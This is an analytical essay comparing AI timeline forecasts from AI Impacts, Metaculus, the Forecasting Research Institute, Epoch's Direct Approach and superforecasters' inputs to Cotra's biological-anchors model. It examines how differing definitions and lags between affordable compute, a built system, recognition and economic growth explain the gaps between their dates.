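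In its results for 2023, AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. This question is also about feasibility, so the 69 years are not the time between building such machines and putting them to work. If anything, "could be built" points to an earlier event than "can accomplish", since it doesn't require anyone to have built the machines.

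The date for full automation should be no later than the date for HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, because occupations consist of tasks. The survey put full automation later, but no participant had to contradict themselves to produce that result. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants got the HLMI question and others got the one on full automation.

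The difference has several possible explanations. The word "labour" may have made respondents think of employers, unions and regulation, even though the question concerned feasibility. They may have pictured particular occupations that seemed very hard to automate, whereas "every task" is more abstract. They may have thought that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding which one to do next. Only the first explanation would mean that the answers include a real deployment lag, and the survey results don't show how much of the 69 years it explains.

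Sarma and colleagues treat the difference as an effect of framing, which seems right, but they paraphrase HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The actual definition, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, is much harder to meet. A later date for full automation would be reasonable under their paraphrase, because full automation would then be the more demanding milestone, but it is hard to justify under the actual definition.

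The answers on full automation are also unstable. Their median was 2164 in the 2022 survey and moved 48 years earlier in the next survey, 14 months later, while the HLMI median moved by 13 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that the two questions have always received very different answers. Its main figure for 2022, a median of 2059 for HLMI, excludes the answers on full automation, although it describes the two concepts as similar. A median that combined both sets of answers would have been later.

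AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, from a survey in December 2024. The median date for HLMI was 2042, though the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress. According to Todd, the same respondents' median date for AI solving a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. A question about when the solution was announced would resolve to 2026, while one about when it was accepted might resolve to 2028 or 2030.

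The 2054 date is also 12 years after the respondents' median for machines that outperform people at every task. The two dates could still be consistent, since nobody has shown that human workers can solve these problems either. But the gap suggests, like the answers on full automation, that people answer such questions one at a time without checking whether one event includes another. Small differences in the wording of the HLMI question, such as whether a machine must exist or only be possible, may therefore have little effect on the answers.

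### Agreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy on earlier questions) and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants gave the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

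The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This cost condition is looser than the one AI Impacts uses, but requiring commercial availability adds a delay that neither AI Impacts nor Metaculus includes, because a system that a company keeps for its own researchers does not count.

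Agreement can add a further delay. Suppose the company in the invented case starts selling its system in October 2030, and the system meets the panel's definition. Many panellists would probably wait at least for the outside tests in March 2031, and the institute would learn that they agreed only when it next asked them. The recognition delay would then be about six months. It could be much longer, because the definition covers every non-physical occupation and nobody could test them all quickly. It could also be negative, if an impressive system persuaded most panellists before it met the definition.

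A footnote to the results describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This wording doesn't require agreement, so the date in the invented case would be October 2030. It also uses the best humans as the benchmark instead of the 90th-percentile professional, and leaves out the cost limit. The main account of the question is more detailed and probably the better guide, but some participants may not have had a majority vote in mind.

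The vote is also partly hypothetical, because *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes the panel as a three-year survey. Anyone who answers "2050" has to imagine what a similar panel would think long after the real one has ended. In the discussion there, a critic objected to how the institute had reported an earlier question about the state of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the world most resembled a rapid-progress scenario, and the institute had presented this figure as a probability. But someone could be certain that the scenario would not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it had. The institute corrected the wording. The AGI question avoids that mistake by asking participants for a real probability, but this is the probability that a panel would vote that the system exists, not the probability that it exists.

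The median expert gave an 80% probability that the majority will agree before 2100. Conditional on that, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. These years can't be compared directly with a Metaculus median, which isn't conditional on the event happening this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

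Delay in recognizing a system probably explains little of the wait until 2050. The same experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, which leaves 20 years before the vote. Unless they think experts will refuse for many years to acknowledge a system already on sale, they must expect most of that time to go to developing broader abilities and making them cheap enough.

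Some evidence also suggests that the panel's dates are too late. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress most, and that experts had underestimated it too. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their record so far is a better reason to move capability forecasts earlier than to shorten the later stages by the same amount.

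### Comparing the dates

The table gives the latest medians, together with what each question would record in the invented case if the system met that question's definition.

| Question | Event | Date in the invented case | Answers given | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | First public description | October 2030 | By 26 October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general | First public description | October 2030 | By 26 October 2026 | November 2030 |
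| AI Impacts, HLMI | Feasibility | January 2030 or earlier | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Agreement by most panellists | Probably after March 2031 | April and May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Impacts date is about 12 years later than the Metaculus date for a general system. If all these forecasters had the same system in mind, the AI Impacts date would come first, because a system has to be feasible before anyone can announce it. Allowing for a delay between feasibility and announcement makes the disagreement slightly larger. The different survey dates don't explain the gap, because in February 2025, two months after the researchers answered, the Metaculus median was April 2030, also about 12 years before their date.

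The different definitions probably explain some of the 12-year gap. A system could pass the four Metaculus tests and still be worse than people at nursing, plumbing or managing a company, all of which count for HLMI. The two groups of forecasters may also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The panel's date is later than the Metaculus date, as the order of events would suggest, but the difference is hard to explain by delay alone. A company would have to describe its system publicly in 2030, and most experts would have to not agree that AGI exists until 2050. Using the panel's unconditional median adds another seven years. The eight years between the AI Impacts median and the panel's conditional median seem a more plausible delay for release and recognition. But they don't measure that delay reliably, because the panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date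 earlier.

None of these events requires the economic growth by which Cotra defines TAI. A world economy that doubles every two and a half years grows by about 32% a year. On Metaculus, the median forecast for annual world growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. Only 35 people had answered, so this is weak evidence. But most of them evidently expect growth on Cotra's scale to come more than five years after AGI, if at all.

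## Epoch's Direct Approach: from affordable compute to compute actually used

Cotra estimated the training requirement from biology, whereas Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates it from the performance of language models. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if a judge cannot tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. The reverse doesn't hold, because a Go program can play very well in a recognisably inhuman way. Imitating an expert is therefore harder than being as competent as one, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper estimate of the compute needed to do the work.

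### From scaling laws to a compute requirement

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's errors to its size and its training data. Barnett and Besiroglu use one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Their sum measures the average difference per token between the model's text and human text.

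A judge reading the text gathers a little evidence from each token. If each token gives half as much evidence, an ideal judge needs twice as many tokens to reach the same confidence. Human judges use the evidence less efficiently, so the method multiplies the number of tokens by a "slowdown" factor, with a median of 53. The result, which Barnett and Besiroglu call k-performance, is the average length of text a human judge needs to recognise the model.

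With the constants above, making this length ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute. By this formula, Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would last about 400 tokens before a human judge was 90% confident. Epoch AI's target was scientific research. AI that could do this cheaply would probably be transformative. Epoch's staff estimated that it would need a k-performance of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, which requires about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

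That figure is very uncertain. The staff's range for the length of text alone corresponds to a range of 13 orders of magnitude in compute. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest estimating the slowdown factor more precisely with an experiment in which volunteers read a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed, since it also depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

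### Which event the 2029 median dates

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* dates TAI to the first year in which the largest training run's "effective FLOP" exceeds the requirement. Effective FLOP is the amount of compute that would give the same performance without better algorithms. For each year, the model calculates it by multiplying projected spending on the run by the FLOP a dollar buys, and then by a factor for better algorithms.

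Because the requirement is an upper estimate, Epoch AI lowers it before making the comparison. On a logarithmic scale, it cuts the distance between the requirement and 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run at the time, by two-sevenths. This lowers the midpoint from 5 × 10^34 FLOP to about 10^32. Effective compute grows about eightfold a year at the model's central growth rates, so the adjustment makes the date about three years earlier.

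The published median is 2029. The probability is 10% by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050, 90% by 2084 and 91% by 2100.

Epoch AI variously describes this output as the date when TAI "will be deployed", is "being trained", is "achievable" or has "arrived". These could be years apart, but the calculation only compares effective FLOP with the requirement. It adds no time for building a data centre, carrying out the training run, releasing the system or putting it to use, so the 2029 median is an affordability date. Epoch AI also warns that the median does not represent the authors' overall view of when TAI will arrive.

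In *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an Epoch AI essay from May 2023, Barnett dated TAI mainly by its economic effect, as the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak. He thought this would probably happen within 15 years without heavy regulation, major war or similar disruption. After allowing for such delays and for possible errors in his reasoning, he put his own median at 2045. The interactive model's median was then 2036, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Barnett, who helped develop the method, thus expected the economic effect about nine years after the model's date, although some of that gap reflects doubts about the model.

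The median has since moved from 2036 to 2029, probably in large part because Epoch AI changed its assumption about spending. In October 2023 it raised the assumed annual growth in spending on the largest run from 34–91% to 146–246%, though the page's technical appendix still has the older range. Starting from $61 million in 2023, spending on the largest run would reach $1.1 billion in 2029 at the midpoint of the older range and about $40 billion at the midpoint of the newer one. Hadshar also entered superforecasters' much lower estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, which moved the median to 2065, a shift longer than most plausible delays between a run becoming affordable and someone carrying it out.

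### What developers can pay and what they do pay

The interactive model's spending figures lie between what developers could pay and what they actually pay. Epoch AI starts with an estimate of what GPT-4 cost and extrapolates from past growth in spending. It also caps spending on a single training run at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of the world's annual output. The midpoint of that range was about $165 billion in 2023, more than 2,000 times what the largest run cost.

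Up to 2025, actual spending kept up with the projection. The midpoint of the newer growth range gives about $530 million for that year, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. The projection for 2026 is $1.6 billion, but in July Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer may have done a larger run without disclosing its size.

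Developers could have paid for a larger run. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and $1.6 billion is about 3% of that. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and to other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what companies pay for before the final run, including small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release.

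GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer spending less on a training run than it could. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The reason was that new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and in post-training, developers improve its performance on tasks such as reasoning and coding. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer using the new techniques could spend $2 million on post-training and $20 million on pre-training, and match a model that had the same post-training budget but $200 million of pre-training.

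OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because the experiments would have taken too much time or compute while competitors were gaining on it. Time for such experiments is part of the lag between being able to afford a training run and carrying it out. However, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, so the smaller run didn't delay those capabilities. Spending less than the affordable amount delays TAI only if TAI requires the full amount.

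If a developer spends less than it could, the resulting delay depends on how fast effective compute is growing. At the interactive model's central growth rates, a developer that always spends a tenth of what it could would reach the requirement about a year later than if it spent the full amount. Once spending levels off and only hardware and algorithms improve, the delay would be about two years.

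Epoch AI expected the next flagship, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training had started as a very small part of the total, so developers could expand it cheaply at first, but not for much more than a year. Meanwhile, they had continued to build data centres. According to Lee (2025), the largest could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a nine-month run using the whole site would use about seven times as much compute as Grok 4's.

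### How long clusters and training runs take

Paying for a run's compute is much cheaper than buying the chips for it. In the interactive model, the price of each FLOP is based on spreading a chip's cost over its working life, which is about three years when hardware is improving by 30% a year. A nine-month run uses a quarter of that life, so a $40 billion run would need about $160 billion worth of chips at once, although the developer could use them for other work afterwards.

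Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes to get hardware at various scales. A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use to train models, and a fab is a chip factory.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
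| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. For sites of a gigawatt or more, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, as of November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* assumes it takes 150 days after the roof is completed to fit out the interior, install and connect the computers, and start operation.

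A site can also be used long before it is complete. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was already training a model at the first site there. *GPT 6* takes that model to be GPT-6. The time to the first usable building is therefore a better guide to the lag than the time to a finished campus, unless the training run needs the whole campus.

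The training run itself is shorter, at about six months for a typical frontier run in mid-2026. That estimate works back from the trend in Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, which finds that the duration of the largest language-model runs has grown by about 40% a year since 2020 and expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around May 2027. The limit exists because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and eventually overtakes one that started earlier. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Release usually adds a few more months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* allows about three when it matches models to the year in which OpenAI paid for them.

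A developer that already has a suitable cluster could therefore go from starting a run to releasing the model in about nine months to a year. If it has to build a gigawatt site first, the total is roughly two to four and a half years.

Only the part of this delay that exceeds past delays should be added to the 2029 median. The interactive model's spending trend comes from runs that developers actually carried out, so it already includes the time they took to obtain chips and a place to put them. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time, though it allows that the increase might be only four months. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, about a tenth of the $160 billion needed for the run in 2029, so the extra delay would be about a year, which would move the median to 2030. Cotra's spending forecast depends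 more on what a developer would be willing to pay, so her date leaves out more of the construction time.

Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow the growth of developers' compute and delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Spending does not yet show this slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the forecast had assumed 2.2-fold growth. The capacity of single sites is a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that no site will have much more capacity than Colossus 2, the current largest, until the second half of 2027.

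Developers can also shorten the wait by taking over existing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic and Google now rent compute from SpaceX. Renting shortens the lag for one developer, but it doesn't help if a training run needs more chips than exist.

### What a common table of forecasts leaves out

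In January 2023, shortly before the Direct Approach appeared, Epoch AI published a literature review with a table of ten forecasts headed "Probability of TAI/AGI by…". Five came from explicit models and five from people's judgment. One of the ten, by Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, is for a system that can pass a difficult Turing test against a very capable person with access to experts.

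Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model treats AI research since about 1956 as a series of failed attempts, and estimates the chance of success from the number of failures and the amount of research still to come. The "phase transitions" model uses the history of economic growth to estimate when a much faster kind of growth will begin. A model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, estimates when hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will all be sufficient.

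| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | System publicly described | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | System developed | 2043 |
| Cotra's 2020 model | Training affordable | 2052 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | System feasible | 2059 |
| Whole brain emulation | Emulation feasible | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Research succeeds | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Faster economic growth begins | After 2100 |

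Epoch AI acknowledges that the sources define AGI and TAI differently and "forecast slightly different things", and it advises extra caution about the averages. It describes each method separately, noting that Cotra estimates when training would be feasible and that the emulation model does not estimate a date for TAI. But it doesn't convert the dates to a common event before averaging them.

Samotsvety's date for a finished system is nine years earlier than the date Cotra's model gives for affordable compute. A lag between affordable compute and a finished system can't explain this difference, because the lag would have to be negative. If the system takes two years to build and train after the compute becomes affordable, Samotsvety's date implies affordability in 2041, 11 years before Cotra's date. Either Samotsvety expected a cheaper system or faster progress towards affording it, or the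 system in its question is less capable than Cotra's.

Readers could also mistake some of the table's numbers for actual forecasts. Where a source gave only a few probabilities, Epoch AI fitted a curve to fill in the rest. Karnofsky had written that there was more than a 10% chance of TAI by 2036, but Epoch AI did not use that statement when fitting his curve, which puts the chance at 24% by 2030. The review warns that this curve probably misses important parts of his view. A required lag calculated from his 2030 figure would depend mostly on the choice of curve.

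The weighted medians in the table are 2089 for the explicit models and 2045 for the human judgments, but this does not mean that explicit models generally give later dates than human judgment. Most of the 44-year gap comes from models such as semi-informative priors, which put much of their probability centuries ahead. Ordinary delays in building or releasing a system are far too short to explain the gap. Cotra's model alone is only seven years later than the judgment median, and the Direct Approach, also an explicit model, now has an earlier median than any forecast in the table.

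## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

A gap between Cotra's affordability date and a Metaculus median is hard to interpret because the two dates come from different people, who may disagree about AI. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute comes closer to comparing forecasts from a single group. Some of its superforecasters predicted the price of computation, spending on training runs and progress in algorithms, which are all inputs to Cotra's model. Nearly all of the superforecasters later gave their own probabilities for AGI and TAI. The institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar put the predictions about computation into Cotra's model, so the resulting affordability dates can be compared with the group's direct answers.

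### The tournament and the later survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some experts specialised in AI, and others in biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasoning. They could revise their answers until 31 October.

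The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so on long-run questions it paid participants for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast. It also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents skill at predicting others' forecasts as a possible early sign of a reliable forecaster, but it can only be a good sign if the group as a whole is roughly right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that over four months, neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views through discussion.

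Between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters and 58 or 59 experts answered a survey that asked directly about AGI and TAI. They worked alone and received no reward for accuracy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so some respondents may have seen it before answering while others had not.

### The inputs compared

Each of the three questions about computation had 31 or 32 answers from superforecasters. The analysis *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* infers rates of change from the median answers. It compares 2024 with 2050 for prices and spending, and 2024 with 2030 for algorithms.

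| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | How the questions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Superforecasters predicted retail prices, and large companies pay less |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Cotra includes savings specific to machine learning |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Superforecasters may have overlooked unreleased models |
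| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | Cotra assumes developers have a transformative model to aim for |
| Time for the training requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | Superforecasters predicted progress in image classification only |

Cotra estimates that large companies pay a half to a third of the usual price. The analysis attributes most of the fivefold difference in FLOP per dollar to this discount, although the discount accounts for only 40% to 65% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's figure in the table comes from her 2022 update. Her 2020 spreadsheet has about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, slightly less than the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters' starting price alone would therefore make training affordable a little earlier than in her original model.

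The difference in spending matters most. Many superforecasters estimated the cost of the largest training runs at the time and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting their budgets, or that a shortage of data would keep models small. Cotra instead started from how much a company could raise if it believed a transformative model was within reach.

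The tournament question asked how much developers *will* spend, so the answers depend partly on when forecasters expect powerful AI. A forecaster who thinks TAI is a century away has little reason to predict a $100 billion training run in 2050, even if several companies could pay for one. Cotra's model produces a later date with that forecast than with a forecast of what companies could pay. That date is not purely an affordability date, because it includes some of the delay from developers choosing to spend less.

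### When training becomes affordable

The tournament had no question about how much compute a transformative model would need, so the analysis keeps Cotra's 2020 estimates. The table shows the probability that training is affordable by each year.

| Inputs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
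| Superforecasters' most favourable | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters' least favourable | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

With the superforecasters' medians, the probability is also about 35% by 2070. A straight line from there to 60% in 2100 crosses 50% in 2088, which fits the stated median of about 2090. The companion analysis, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives about 2080. Both analyses compare their figure with Cotra's arrival forecasts for TAI. Her median affordability date is 2052, about 38 years before 2090 and 28 years before 2080.

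For the last two rows, the analysis sets each input to the end of the superforecasters' 90% range that makes training affordable earliest or latest. It treats the results as equivalent to a 90% interval, but they probably span a wider one, since the inputs are unlikely to all take their most favourable values together unless they are closely related.

The superforecasters' date is much later than Cotra's, even though they expected faster algorithmic progress, because her model only lets algorithms reduce the compute requirement by one to five orders of magnitude. At the superforecasters' rates, the gap between the compute required and the compute a project can buy at first halves about once a year, only a little more slowly than at Cotra's. If the limit is three orders of magnitude, algorithmic progress with a halving time of 1.6 years reaches it in 16 years. After that, only cheaper hardware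 and higher spending narrow the gap, and at the superforecasters' rates they take nearly three years to halve it. In the simplified medium-horizon calculation for Cotra's model, these inputs and a limit of three orders of magnitude move the crossing from 2046 to about 2080.

The same limit probably explains why the model's output hardly changed when the analysis slowed the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress to one halving every 2.7 years, much as Cotra had slowed hers.

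The superforecasters' spending input has proved too low. Growth from $35 million in 2024 with a doubling time of 8.4 years implies a median of about $300 million for the largest training run in 2050. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 cost more than that to train in 2025, and the largest run of 2023 cost well over the $35 million the superforecasters expected for 2024.

They also underestimated what AI would be able to do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better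 than a simple extrapolation of trends. The median of about 2090 is therefore a poor guide to when training will be affordable, but the superforecasters' answers can still show how their forecasts for different events relate.

### The required lag to 2070

In the survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% probability of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% probability of TAI by then. The survey counted TAI as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds its highest previous level by more than 15%. The affordability curve passes both probabilities between 2030, when it is at 3%, and 2050, when it is at 20%. With a straight line between those points, training has a 13% probability of being affordable by

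2030 + 20 × (13 − 3)/(20 − 3) ≈ 2042,

and a 3.75% probability by

2030 + 20 × (3.75 − 3)/(20 − 3) ≈ 2031.

The required lag is about 28 years for AGI and about 39 years for TAI.

The straight line is a reasonable approximation. It would put 17% at about 2035 if applied to Cotra's own curve over the same 20 years, and her spreadsheet reaches 17% in 2036. The uncertainty in the inputs matters much more. The lag to AGI rises to about 35 years with the superforecasters' most favourable inputs and falls to eight with their least favourable, though the lag to TAI is still about 31 years with the latter.

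More realistic spending would make training affordable sooner and lengthen the lag. With Cotra's 2020 inputs, the probability that training is affordable reaches 13% in about 2033, and the lag to AGI becomes 37 years. Assuming very slow progress in hardware and spending would shorten the lag, but actual spending has already been much higher than the superforecasters expected.

### Why delay is a poor explanation

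A 28-year lag would mean a developer could pay for enough compute in 2042 and still not have AGI until 2070. On current evidence, building a gigawatt site, training a model on it and releasing it takes roughly two to four and a half years. Design problems, missing data or regulation could lengthen this, but they would have to add more than two decades to explain the lag.

The calculation also attributes to the superforecasters a view they never expressed. They predicted prices, spending and algorithms, but the training requirements came from Cotra. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* notes that, judging by their comments, the superforecasters would probably not have accepted her assumptions. Several teams wrote that more computing power would not be enough for AGI, which would also need a fundamental breakthrough or a better understanding of the human mind. A forecaster who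 believes this can expect Cotra's amount of compute to be affordable in 2042 without expecting it to bring AGI any closer.

Doubt about whether the compute is sufficient can fully replace the lag as an explanation. Suppose training has a 35% probability of being affordable by 2070, and AGI follows immediately if the compute is sufficient. A 37% chance that it is sufficient then gives a 13% probability of AGI by 2070. With a five-year lag, that chance would have to be about 42%, because the probability of affordability is only 31% by 2065. For people who doubted that scaling would work, these chances seem more natural than a belief that developers would wait 28 years.

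The training requirement also strongly affects the dates. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a personal follow-up to the analysis, calls it a very important driver of the model's output. When Hadshar put superforecasters' inputs into the Direct Approach, which has a lower central training requirement, the median was 2065 instead of about 2090. The models differ in other ways too, but the 25-year difference is nearly as long as the lag that the AGI answer requires.

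Other answers from the superforecasters imply very different lags. During the tournament, some of them predicted when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and when an "advanced AI" system would be trained, tested and publicly known. The tests for that system matched those in Metaculus's general question, except that the system had to learn an old Atari game instead of assembling the model car. The table compares each answer with the year in which affordability reaches the same probability.

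| Event | Superforecasters' answer | Training affordable with the same probability | Required lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI publicly known | 50% by 2060 | 2088 | −28 years |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% by 2050 | 2051 | About 0 |
| AGI, in the survey | 13% by 2070 | 2042 | 28 years |
| TAI, in the survey | 3.75% by 2070 | 2031 | 39 years |

The lag for advanced AI can be negative because a system could pass those four tests without being able to transform the economy, and training it might take much less compute. The Bostrom question is harder to reconcile with a long delay. The superforecasters gave a 74.8% probability that he would affirm AGI by 2100, but their inputs give only a 60% probability that training is affordable by then. A delay between affordability and AGI cannot make the first probability higher than the second. Neither can a 63% chance that Cotra's amount of compute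 is never enough, unless AGI arrives by a cheaper method.

Interpolating linearly between the answers for 2050 and 2100 gives a 42% probability that Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of AGI by 2070, more than three times the survey's 13% for AGI. The definitions probably account for some of the difference. The survey's AGI had to be cheap and "fully substitutable for human labor", or to power a comparably profound transformation, and Bostrom might accept less. The respondents also differed, with only 27 to 32 superforecasters answering the Bostrom question, compared with 78 in the survey.

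Even within the survey, the answers about AGI are somewhat inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years" (by the end of 2072). The two extra years can hardly explain the difference. Some of those who agreed probably had an easier kind of AGI in mind, or agreed without estimating a probability. Asking differently could therefore have produced a figure higher than 13% and a shorter lag.

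### AGI and economic growth in the survey

The gap between the median forecasts for 2070, 13% for AGI and 3.75% for TAI, is better evidence about delay because it doesn't depend on Cotra's training requirements. The same people made both forecasts. If TAI always involves AGI, the medians imply roughly a 29% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, given AGI by then. The typical forecaster's ratio could differ from this ratio of medians.

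Such a figure could reflect an expected delay between AGI and rapid growth, or a belief that AGI may never cause growth that fast. Suppose the probability of AGI rises steadily from zero in 2030 to 13% in 2070. It reaches 3.75% in about 2042, so if growth always follows AGI after a fixed lag, that lag is also about 28 years. The answers fit equally well with no lag and a 71% chance that AGI never causes such growth. The survey asked about only one year, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

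The AGI question is also an imperfect measure of when a capable system exists. It counts a scenario in which AI powers a transformation as profound as full substitution for human labour would bring, "in economic terms or otherwise". Some of the 13% may therefore reflect expectations of an economic effect. If so, the probability that a capable system merely exists by 2070 could be higher than 13%, and the survey would understate the expected gap between having the system and seeing rapid growth. The words "or otherwise" also allow for AI transforming politics or war without much change in measured output, in which case the TAI condition might never be met.

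Cotra's definition of TAI requires growth of about 32% a year, compared with 15% in the survey's. A coherent forecaster who gives the survey's TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070 should therefore give Cotra's no more than that. The required lag before growth reaches her threshold is then at least 39 years, which is even harder to explain by delay alone.

The growth answers also contradict each other. In a separate question, superforecasters estimated the probability that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a year before 2100. Their median was 3%, lower than the 3.75% for the same growth by 2070, although anything that happens by 2070 also happens by 2100. Taking medians can't have caused this, because if every respondent had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. Each question received 78 answers, presumably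 from the same people, so some of them must have contradicted themselves.

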